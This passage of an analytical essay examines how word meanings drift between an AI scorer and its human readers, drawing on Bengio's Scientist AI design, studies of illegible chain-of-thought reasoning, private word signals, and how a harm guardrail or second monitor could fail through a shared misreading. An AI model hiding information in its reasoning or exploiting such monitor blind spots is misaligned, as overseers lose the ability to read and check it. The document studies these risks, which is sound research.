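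The study attributes the growth in unusual terms to general capability training with reinforcement learning. In an online discussion of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a respondent repeated the word count for "autop", a term the model o3 used for the machinery that was testing it, and found a similar rise. The respondent's best guess was that the word came from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method.

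Whether such text carries information is still in dispute. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tested 14 models and found that three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible. According to the author's summary of the paper, accuracy dropped heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its own reasoning. This suggests that the model was using the rest, though cutting pieces out of any text may hurt a model that has to continue from it. Across many answers to the same question, however, illegible reasoning did no better or worse than legible reasoning.

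Part of the effect may come from how the model is hosted rather than from training. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the R1 experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30 instead of 4.30, and no answer scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original. A checker who finds gibberish should try another host before concluding that the model is the cause.

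Researchers have produced the effect deliberately. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from late 2025, trained small models on mathematics under several settings. Under some of these, especially those that made word choice very random, the models reached high accuracy with nonsensical reasoning. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the text before it means what it seems to mean. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist William Merrill, who sees no guarantee that the chain of thought is meaningful "in any sense".

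This affects the doctor if a report prints the scorer's reasoning beside the posterior. She will probably skip a string of nonsense, but a readable sentence containing "illusions" is more likely to mislead her, because she will give the word its ordinary meaning.

### When people change the word

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on machines that develop their own languages, notes that drift has a common basis in machines and people, since both adapt to conventions they share with other speakers. When people change how they use a word, however, readers learn the new meaning but the scorer does not, because its training data stop at some date.

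In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be round under its own gravity and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto does not meet the last condition, so "The solar system has nine planets" became false even though the solar system had not changed. A scorer whose data ended in 2005 would still give the sentence a high probability. A scorer with newer data has learned from some textbooks that list nine planets and others that list eight. If it treats these as conflicting measurements, it will split its probability between the two numbers, even though astronomers agree that the current definition gives eight.

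The meaning of "high blood pressure" changed in the United States in 2017, when the main American heart associations lowered the systolic threshold from 140 to 130 mmHg. European guidelines kept 140. "The drug helps adults with high blood pressure" now covers more people under the American definition, including people whom older trials never enrolled. Those trials therefore support the American reading less well than a scorer might assume.

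Scientific terms also change meaning with the theory behind them. Under one definition from 1923, an acid is a substance that gives up a proton, so every acid contains hydrogen. Under another, from the chemist Gilbert Lewis, an acid accepts a pair of electrons, so boron trifluoride is an acid even though it has no hydrogen. Chemists still use both definitions, and "All acids contain hydrogen" is true only under the first.

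A hypothesis that contains a term whose meaning has changed should carry a date and define the term, as in "high blood pressure (130 or above)". The checker can find out which definition the scorer uses by asking about cases that the old and new definitions classify differently, such as Pluto or a patient with a reading of 135.

### Checks for drift

The basic check is to repeat the earlier tests whenever the developer updates the model. Locating the threshold for "usually" takes about seven questions, so the checker can do it after every update. She should compare each result with her first measurement as well as the previous one. If each update raises the threshold by one percentage point, no single step looks alarming, but 30 updates move it from 0.5 to 0.8. After 14 successes in 20, that shift lowers the posterior from 0.71 to 0.41.

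In the second check, the checker gives the generator's hypothesis to people, or to a model that has never trained with the generator, and asks them to predict the results for new patients. If the scorer predicts much better from the same sentence, the sentence may carry information that the doctors cannot see. The scorer may also just be better at arithmetic, so the checker should make the same comparison with hypotheses that a person wrote. If the scorer does better only with the generator's sentences, that suggests the meaning of the words has drifted.

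Swapping synonyms directly tests for a private signal. Suppose the generator has come to write "usually" for drugs that work 60 per cent of the time and "generally" for drugs that work 90 per cent of the time, while doctors treat the two words as equivalent. For the scorer, 14 successes in 20 have a likelihood of 0.124 under "usually" and 0.0089 under "generally", so swapping the words changes the likelihood by a factor of 14.

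Counting words takes less work than checking their meanings, but it catches less. A comparison of word frequencies with those in web text picked out both "illusions" and "watchers", although only one had an unstable meaning. A count would also miss a new threshold for "usually" if the word remained as common as before. The checker can use counts to choose which words to examine, then collect the passages where each word appears and see whether one definition fits them all.

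In Bengio's design, each variable gets its meaning from a sentence. In November 2025 he suggested another check for this design, using evaluations to make sure that a variable's meaning inside the system matches the meaning an ordinary language model would give it. These would be easy to run on thousands of statements, and there is some evidence for the idea. Lazaridou and colleagues trained one listener to respond to human captions and then froze it. The listener's success with each message significantly predicted whether people would succeed with it.

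The objection is that the ordinary model has a gap of its own. Because gaps in log-likelihood add up,

gap between scorer and doctor = gap between scorer and reference model + gap between reference model and doctor

Suppose the reference model takes "usually" to mean above 0.5 and the doctor takes it to mean above 0.8. A scorer that matches the reference model exactly passes the evaluation, even though its gap with the doctor is 1.26 nats after 14 successes in 20. A scorer that had moved to the doctor's reading would fail. The evaluation can show that a scorer's reading has moved away from the reference model's, but to tell whether the change was for the worse, the checker has to measure the gap between the reference model and real doctors.

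She also needs a reference that stays the same. A company can update a model without changing its name, so keeping a copy of an open model is safer. Many ordinary models have also been through reinforcement learning, so a version saved before that stage is a better choice. A system that knows more than the reference will disagree with it about facts. If the questions state the facts, as in "a drug works in 70 of every 100 patients; does it usually work?", the two can disagree only about meaning.

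### Countermeasures and what they cost

A developer can try to prevent drift during training by subtracting from the reward the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the word probabilities of the trained model and those of the original. In the game with two scenes, this penalty removed nearly all of the broken grammar and raised people's success from 0.62 to 0.69, still below the 0.78 of the speaker that had only learned from captions. It also lowered the trained listener's score by three points. The penalty limits changes in the speaker's choice of words but not in what the listener takes those words to mean, and "Mike has a hat" had acquired its extra meaning without any change in the English.

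Freezing the listener prevents it from developing a new convention with the speaker, because it no longer learns. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers against their frozen listener, people's success rose by one to six points with three of the speakers and fell by three points with the fourth. However, the speaker may learn to exploit the listener's weaknesses. The best version of Lewis and colleagues' negotiator beat a program like its frozen partner by 8.3 points to 4.2, but beat people by only 4.6 to 4.2. It had learned to repeat the same demand, which worked less well on people because they often walked away. Only 57 per cent of its negotiations with people ended in a deal, compared with 77 per cent for the program that only imitated people.

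Freezing also reduces performance somewhat. In their version of the translation game, Lu and colleagues found that the German improved by 5.3 BLEU points when they froze the program that wrote the English, and by 11.3 when both programs could adapt. A frozen listener also keeps the definitions it had when it was frozen, so one frozen before 2006 would still classify Pluto as a planet.

The remaining option is to keep training the model on human language. Lu and colleagues did this by combining the reward with training on human translations. With a small weight on the human text, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Larger weights stopped the drift, but the German scored up to 3.6 points lower than with the researchers' own method.

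That method, seeded iterated learning, copies the model, trains the copy briefly on the task, has the original imitate the copy's sentences for a limited number of steps, and then repeats. The limit is meant to let the model pick up regular habits without memorising oddities. The German improved by 12.6 points and the English held steady. However, when the researchers stopped the cycle and went on training for the task, the English score dropped sharply, even after 60,000 steps of training with the method. A developer would therefore have to keep running the cycle for as long as training continues. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that training that mixes in human data can collapse at a late stage, and that seeded iterated learning gives a worse fit to human text. The researchers combined the two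 methods to reduce both weaknesses.

All these figures come from small networks, and the trade-offs could be milder or harsher in a model trained on trillions of words. A penalty or a frozen listener also preserves only the original model's interpretations of words, including any that were already wrong.

### The case for letting the machine learn its own reading

Each of these countermeasures keeps language fixed. Norelli (2023), in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, argues that a machine scientist cannot work with a fixed language, because new phenomena need new ways of speaking. Its language has to adapt while remaining understandable. Norelli concludes that the machine must develop its own interpretation of the language it uses to explain its findings, and should not depend on a rigid interpreter that somebody else wrote.

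His evidence comes from a puzzle in which a hidden rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", sorts rows of coloured shapes. One network proposes rules as strings of words. A second, the interpreter, learns what the words mean from 1,438 rules paired with examples. Given 32 examples for each of 1,132 new puzzles, the system found the rule for 77.7 per cent. It found the rule for 75.4 per cent when the learned interpreter was replaced with the exact one that had generated the puzzles.

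The learned interpreter did better because it could handle badly formed sentences. The exact one failed on "at least one pointing up" because its grammar requires the word "pyramid", while the learned one interpreted it correctly, as a person would. But the advantage was only about 26 puzzles, and it mostly disappeared when the system had much less training data.

Norelli also found that the exact interpreter could use the system's rules 73.7 per cent of the time. So in about 4 per cent of the puzzles, the system predicted correctly from a sentence that did not give an outside interpreter the correct rule. Norelli counts this as flexibility, and he is right about "at least one pointing up". But the learned interpreter also interpreted "at least one two pyramid pointing up" by ignoring "one", and a person might just as reasonably ignore "two". Lazaridou and colleagues count a partner's success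 where outsiders fail as a sign of pragmatic drift.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Norelli trained his two networks separately. The interpreter learned from rules and examples it was given, and never adapted to the quirks of the network that proposes rules. A developer can likewise train a scorer on doctors' verdicts, keep it fixed while the generator trains, and retrain it on new verdicts when medical usage changes, so that its interpretation of words can keep up with its readers'. Each round of training the scorer needs a new panel of doctors, which should include some who have never used the system, since regular users may have picked up its way of using words.

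If the generator needs a concept that doctors have no word for, a new word with a definition and some worked cases is safer than an old word with a new meaning. A doctor who comes across "autop" knows that she has to look it up, but she would see no reason to look up "illusions".

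## Anchoring words to evidence, and abstaining when readings differ

The checks so far test a finished scorer. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the meaning gap while building one. In their design, so much evidence bears on each statement that a wrong reading should fit the evidence badly. Any remaining doubt about a statement's meaning should also make the system more cautious.

### Separating a claim from the act of making it

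Before training, a process called contextualization converts every source into two kinds of records. A factual observation records a measured value, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named person or organisation said or wrote something, with the source, the place of publication and the date. Most ordinary text becomes a communication act.

For example, the Flat Earth Society states on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the society stated this in 2025, and would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis. The system then has to estimate the claim's probability from the rest of the data.

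Whether a statement is recorded as a fact or as a communication act depends on judgement. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while the 2026 paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts, though the designers may treat some scientific statements as factual. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not yet give an algorithm for it.

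Contextualization separates what is true from what people have said. It does not settle what a word such as "recovered" means in a factual observation, such as a trial's records.

Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the records are communication acts, so a system could learn to predict what people write without estimating whether it is true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a record shows someone asserting X, the variables the Explainer suggests for that record include the truth of X.

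Suppose the system gives "the new drug works" a probability of 0.2, and the manufacturer then announces that it works. If the manufacturer would announce this with probability 0.95 for a drug that works and 0.6 for one that doesn't, the probability rises only to

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.28

If an independent hospital made the same announcement, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the result would be 0.64. The result differs, even though the words are identical, because the speakers have different track records.

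During training, each such record is grounds for adjusting the probability of X itself. The rule has no effect when a writer would make the claim equally often whether or not it was true. For instance, a horoscope carries no information about the coming week, so adding the truth of its predictions to the explanation changes nothing.

### Why a hidden meaning should cost more

The rule guarantees that the system has a variable named X, but not that the variable means what a reader would take X to mean. Bengio and colleagues address the problem of meaning in a remark on what they call semantic anchoring.

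They argue that the most compact way to represent the data is to give words the same meaning in a variable's name as in the records. The words that name the variable "the drug lowers blood pressure" also appear in every record of somebody claiming it. A system that gave the words one meaning in the name and another in those records would have to store both.

That meaning has to fit many kinds of evidence at once. The sentence's probability has to be consistent with the probabilities of its paraphrases, translations, entailments and contradictions. Blood-pressure readings from trials should look different if the drug works than if it doesn't. The variable also has to help explain claims by different authors, in different years, fields and languages.

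A hidden meaning might fit some of this evidence. If the variable really meant "the drug lowers blood pressure in trials published in English", it would do well on English papers but badly on a trial reported in Japanese. To fit both, the system would have to store exceptions, which would make the description longer and so lower its prior.

If the prior halves for every extra bit of description, a hidden meaning that takes 20 more bits to describe than the plain one starts out about a million times less probable. If it also makes each of 100 records 10 per cent less probable than the plain meaning does, its disadvantage grows by a factor of about 38,000. It can recover only by predicting other evidence better, and Bengio and colleagues expect that it generally won't.

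The penalty is much smaller for a reading that differs only slightly. "More than 50 per cent of the time" and "more than 80 per cent of the time" take about the same number of bits to state, so description length hardly favours either as the meaning of "usually". Only evidence about how people use the word could decide between them. The argument is strong against bizarre meanings, but it does little to close the gap between the scorer and the doctor in the drug example.

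### Definition, assumption and tests

Bengio and colleagues present anchoring as a reason for their Assumption 4.11, that "with enough contextualized data and computation, the trained Predictor has semantic coverage" for the kinds of statement that matter. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a family of queries if it does not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data deductively warrant doing so. Any remaining ambiguity must appear as uncertainty in the Predictor's probabilities.

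Their claim that the system will be accurate depends on this assumption, because they count a Predictor as accurate only if it covers the intended interpretation.

Coverage requires the scorer only to leave the doctor's reading some probability, not to choose it. But the definition gives no figure for "confidently". Bengio and colleagues do give figures for the similar idea of epistemic caution. At a level of 0.1, a Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the ideal posterior is below 0.9. The definition of coverage also doesn't specify whose intention counts. If the generator uses "usually" to mean more than half the time and the doctor takes it to mean four times in five, a system could cover the generator's reading and exclude the doctor's.

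To support the assumption, they point to how well existing language models already handle meaning. The Predictor would not start from such a model, because it has to train only on contextualized data. But they argue that these data keep all the information in ordinary text, so a Predictor that learned from them well should be about as skilled.

They ask anyone who builds the system to test the assumption. Some of the tests they list could be used on any scorer, including minimal pairs and tests with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments. Other tests suit this design in particular. A tester can compare the probability of "X" with that of "someone claimed X", which should differ widely when X is a popular falsehood. She can also apply factual phrasing to subjects that the training data covered almost entirely through people's claims, and inspect the statements that the Explainer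 proposes.

The slides *SAI safety case* give a version of the argument in which one step is passing "tests of semantic compatibility". The 2026 paper instead assumes semantic compatibility and leaves the tests to whoever builds the system. None of the tests in the paper involves a panel of readers, so a scorer could pass them all with a threshold for "usually" that its readers don't share.

No implementation appears to have been published since July 2026, so nobody has yet tested the assumption on the system it describes. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, and said Scientist AI was still in development. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio said the organisation had moved to shorter-term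 goals, to show sooner that another way of training can avoid producing systems that cheat. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Where compression could favour the wrong meaning

Until the 1980s, many doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused most stomach ulcers. Textbooks, lectures and patient leaflets agreed, and the claim was easy to translate into other languages. Setting a variable for "stress causes ulcers" to true would have compressed all these records very well.

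Agreement is weaker evidence when people copy one another. Suppose a textbook makes a claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. If five independent textbooks make the claim, the Bayes factor in its favour is 9⁵, or 59,049. If four of them copied the first, the factor is only 9. The system could detect the copying from the sources and dates in the records, if it learns in training to use them.

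In that example the system is wrong about ulcers, but the words may keep their meaning. A change in meaning would be harder to detect. The variable named "stress causes ulcers" could come to mean "medical authorities accept that stress causes ulcers". As long as all the evidence was written by people, both meanings predict the same records. This is a version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they only partly solve.

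They argue that the factual meaning will usually prevail because a single fact can explain claims in many contexts, whereas a system without facts has to account for each claim separately. But "the authorities accept it" is also a single variable that explains many claims. Measurements can distinguish the two meanings. When researchers found bacteria in ulcer patients and cured them with antibiotics, the results contradicted the older textbooks and fitted only the factual meaning. In subjects with few measurements, such as people's motives, the evidence may never separate the two.

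A system might also find a category that predicts better than the one people use. Suppose doctors' notes classify 1,000 patients as depressed or not, and the system finds a category, based on sleep and blood tests, that matches the doctors' verdict for 970 of them. If the system uses the word "depression" for its own category, it needs about 191 more bits to record which 30 notes are exceptions. If the new category lets it assign a 20 per cent higher probability to each patient's actual response to treatment, it saves 0.26 bits per patient, or 263 bits in all, so the change saves more bits than it adds.

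The system could also keep both categories and give its own a new name. It would then need to store a description of how doctors use "depression" instead of the list of exceptions. This saves bits if the description takes fewer than 191, and the saving grows as notes accumulate. With 10,000 notes and the same share of exceptions, the list takes about 1,940 bits, but the description stays the same length. The system should therefore keep the doctors' meaning of a common word that they use consistently. Compression is more likely to replace the meaning of a rare word, or of one whose use follows no short rule.

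Finally, a system cannot account for a reading that it does not represent. In theory the prior gives every possible causal model some probability, but the system averages over only a small number of sets of statements from the Explainer, so a reading that never comes up contributes nothing. An abbreviation might have a special meaning in one hospital that never appears in the training data. The system would then report the same confidence as for an unambiguous sentence. A checker who suspects this has to ask people in that hospital what else the words could mean.

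### The reply on residual drift

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues consider how any remaining drift in meaning would affect safety, especially through the guardrail, the part of the system that estimates harm and blocks risky outputs. The harms they want to prevent require many wrong answers that all support the same harmful plan, so an isolated misreading, like an isolated wrong prediction, does little damage.

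Elsewhere, the paper gives the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 messages to each user for this to happen. If it had a 1 per cent chance of making each mistake independently, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They add that training never rewards such a pattern, because the design does not reward a prediction for what happens after its release. Misreadings that served a harmful plan would also tend to produce inconsistent answers about paraphrases, entailments and contradictions, which training penalises. Where the evidence leaves a meaning in doubt, semantic coverage should keep the dangerous reading under consideration and raise the estimate of harm.

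This is persuasive for independent mistakes, but misreadings of a word often share a cause. If the guardrail takes "harm" to mean physical injury, it will misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. The chance of misjudging them all is then the chance of that one misreading, and 1 per cent is far from negligible. The guardrail's answers would still be consistent, because a system that always uses "harm" narrowly can handle paraphrases and contradictions well.

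Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. They accept that a systematic misreading that favoured the harm would be dangerous, but they expect that such misreadings will be rare and that training will not make them more common. They give structural reasons for this and suggest ways to look for counterexamples, but they have not measured how rare such misreadings are.

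The reply also doesn't help the doctor much, because a scorer that reads "usually" too loosely still gives her the wrong number, even though it causes no disaster of the kind the theorem covers.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online essay on what appears to be the 2025 version of the proposal, describes building a formal language that maps to reality as "extremely difficult if not impossible". The 2026 design avoids much of that problem by relying largely on ordinary language, but this makes the meaning of ordinary words critical. The essay also argues that a system can't learn causes without acting. This objection seems weaker, because the data can include randomised trials that other people ran. A commenter on the essay proposed that an AI system's language for causes should usually match the language people use for similar causes. Anchoring has the same aim, but the commenter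 did not explain how to achieve it.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that some critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as a set of design requirements and recommends adding controls that are partly independent of it. Those controls would have to interpret words independently of the guardrail, because a second monitor that also took "harm" to mean physical injury would make the same mistakes.

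### Acting when a sentence has two readings

The Scaffold, a program that surrounds the Predictor, uses it to estimate the probability of a designated harm both if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. In a toy example from LawZero, a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. Releasing that estimate would have a 30 per cent chance of causing harm, so the system withholds it.

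A simpler rule shows how different readings affect the decision. Suppose a hospital's AI system blocks any action with a probability of serious harm of 0.01 or more. It is considering penicillin for a patient whose chart contains the note "penicillin sensitive". The note probably means that penicillin kills the bacteria in her sample, in which case the probability of serious harm is 0.001. It could also mean that she is allergic, in which case the probability is 0.2. With invented weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two readings, the average is

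0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

The system blocks the injection. A system that kept only the more probable reading would get 0.001 and go ahead.

Keeping the second reading isn't enough if its weight is too low. The average reaches 0.01 when the allergy reading has a weight of about 4.5 per cent. A system that gave that reading 4 per cent would arguably satisfy semantic coverage, but its average would be 0.009, so it would allow the injection.

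Sampling can also miss the allergy reading. If the system draws ten readings at random according to their weights, it has a 35 per cent chance of never drawing that reading, and so of allowing the injection. The chance falls to 12 per cent with 20 draws and about 2 per cent with 100.

Bengio and colleagues instead base their rule on how much the output raises the log odds of harm compared with withholding it. The system has to average the probabilities before it takes log odds. If it averaged the log odds of the two readings instead, the result would be equivalent to a probability of 0.0017, and the injection would pass the simple threshold.

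Comparing the injection with withholding it can also change the decision. If the patient has a 0.001 chance of serious harm without penicillin, the injection raises the log odds of harm by about 3.1. If she has a dangerous infection and the chance is 0.02, the increase is about 0.045. Bengio and colleagues' rule would then allow the injection at almost any setting, although the simple threshold of 0.01 would still block it. They assume that withholding is the conservative choice, and note that cases where it carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

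### What abstaining costs

Suppose that delaying the patient's treatment does one unit of harm and a serious reaction does 100. The threshold of 0.01 is then appropriate, because at that probability the expected harm of acting, 0.01 × 100, equals the harm of the delay.

The system has at least three ways to use both readings. It can average them, act on the worst case among them, or ask the doctor what the note means. Suppose a question costs 0.05 units of her time and always gets the right answer. When the allergy reading has a weight of 0.1, asking has an expected cost of

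0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.24

The second term is the ordinary risk of reaction in patients who turn out not to be allergic, and the third is the delay for those who are.

| Rule | Expected cost if the allergy reading has weight 0.1 | Expected cost if it has weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the more probable reading | 2.09 (gives the drug) | 0.12 (gives the drug) |
| Average the readings | 1.00 (withholds) | 0.12 (gives the drug) |
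| Act on the worst case | 1.00 (withholds) | 1.00 (withholds) |
| Ask, then decide | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Averaging works well if the weights are right. The worst-case rule needs no weights, so it is attractive when the system has little evidence about what a word means. But nearly every sentence has some far-fetched dangerous reading, so the rule would block almost everything. The designers could make it ignore readings below some minimum weight, but then it would need weights again.

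In the first column, asking is worthwhile if the question adds less than 0.81 units of loss. In the second, it is worthwhile only below about 0.02, so the system should act without asking. If the doctor answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the expected loss in the first column rises from 0.24 to 0.38, which is still much lower than the loss from withholding. A doctor answering dozens of such questions a day will probably make more mistakes.

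The wording of the question affects the answer too. A doctor could answer yes to "Do you mean sensitive?" under either reading, while "Has this patient ever reacted badly to penicillin?" distinguishes them. If the doctor doesn't know what the note's author meant, the system should ask the author or the patient.

Excess abstention can do a large amount of harm in total. If 100 patients had the same note and the same weights, the averaging rule would delay treatment for all of them, although about 90 would not be allergic. If all the notes came from one clinic that uses the phrase consistently, a single question could settle most of the cases. Staff who see the system block many harmless actions may start to override it, even when it is right.

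A low limit for each action also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If each of 100 independent actions has a 0.009 probability of serious harm, all of them fall within the limit, but the chance of at least one serious harm is 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, and leave each system's designers to work out how the two limits relate.

### When the output is a probability

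Averaging over readings suits the hospital interpreting "penicillin sensitive" better than it suits a doctor who reads "the drug usually works" and wants a number. The author of "penicillin sensitive" presumably meant one thing, so the weights in the average describe uncertainty about which meaning was intended. But doctors use "usually" in different ways, so no single average suits them all.

The scorer could instead calculate the posterior under each reading and withhold the single figure if the posteriors differ by more than a set tolerance, such as 0.1. After 14 successes in 20, it would show both posteriors with their readings, or ask the doctor which reading she meant. After 140 successes in 200, it would report the single figure, because the two posteriors are almost identical despite the larger gap in log-likelihood. A tolerance in nats would flag the second case, but the scorer would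 then withhold figures more often, including some where the difference wouldn't affect any decision.
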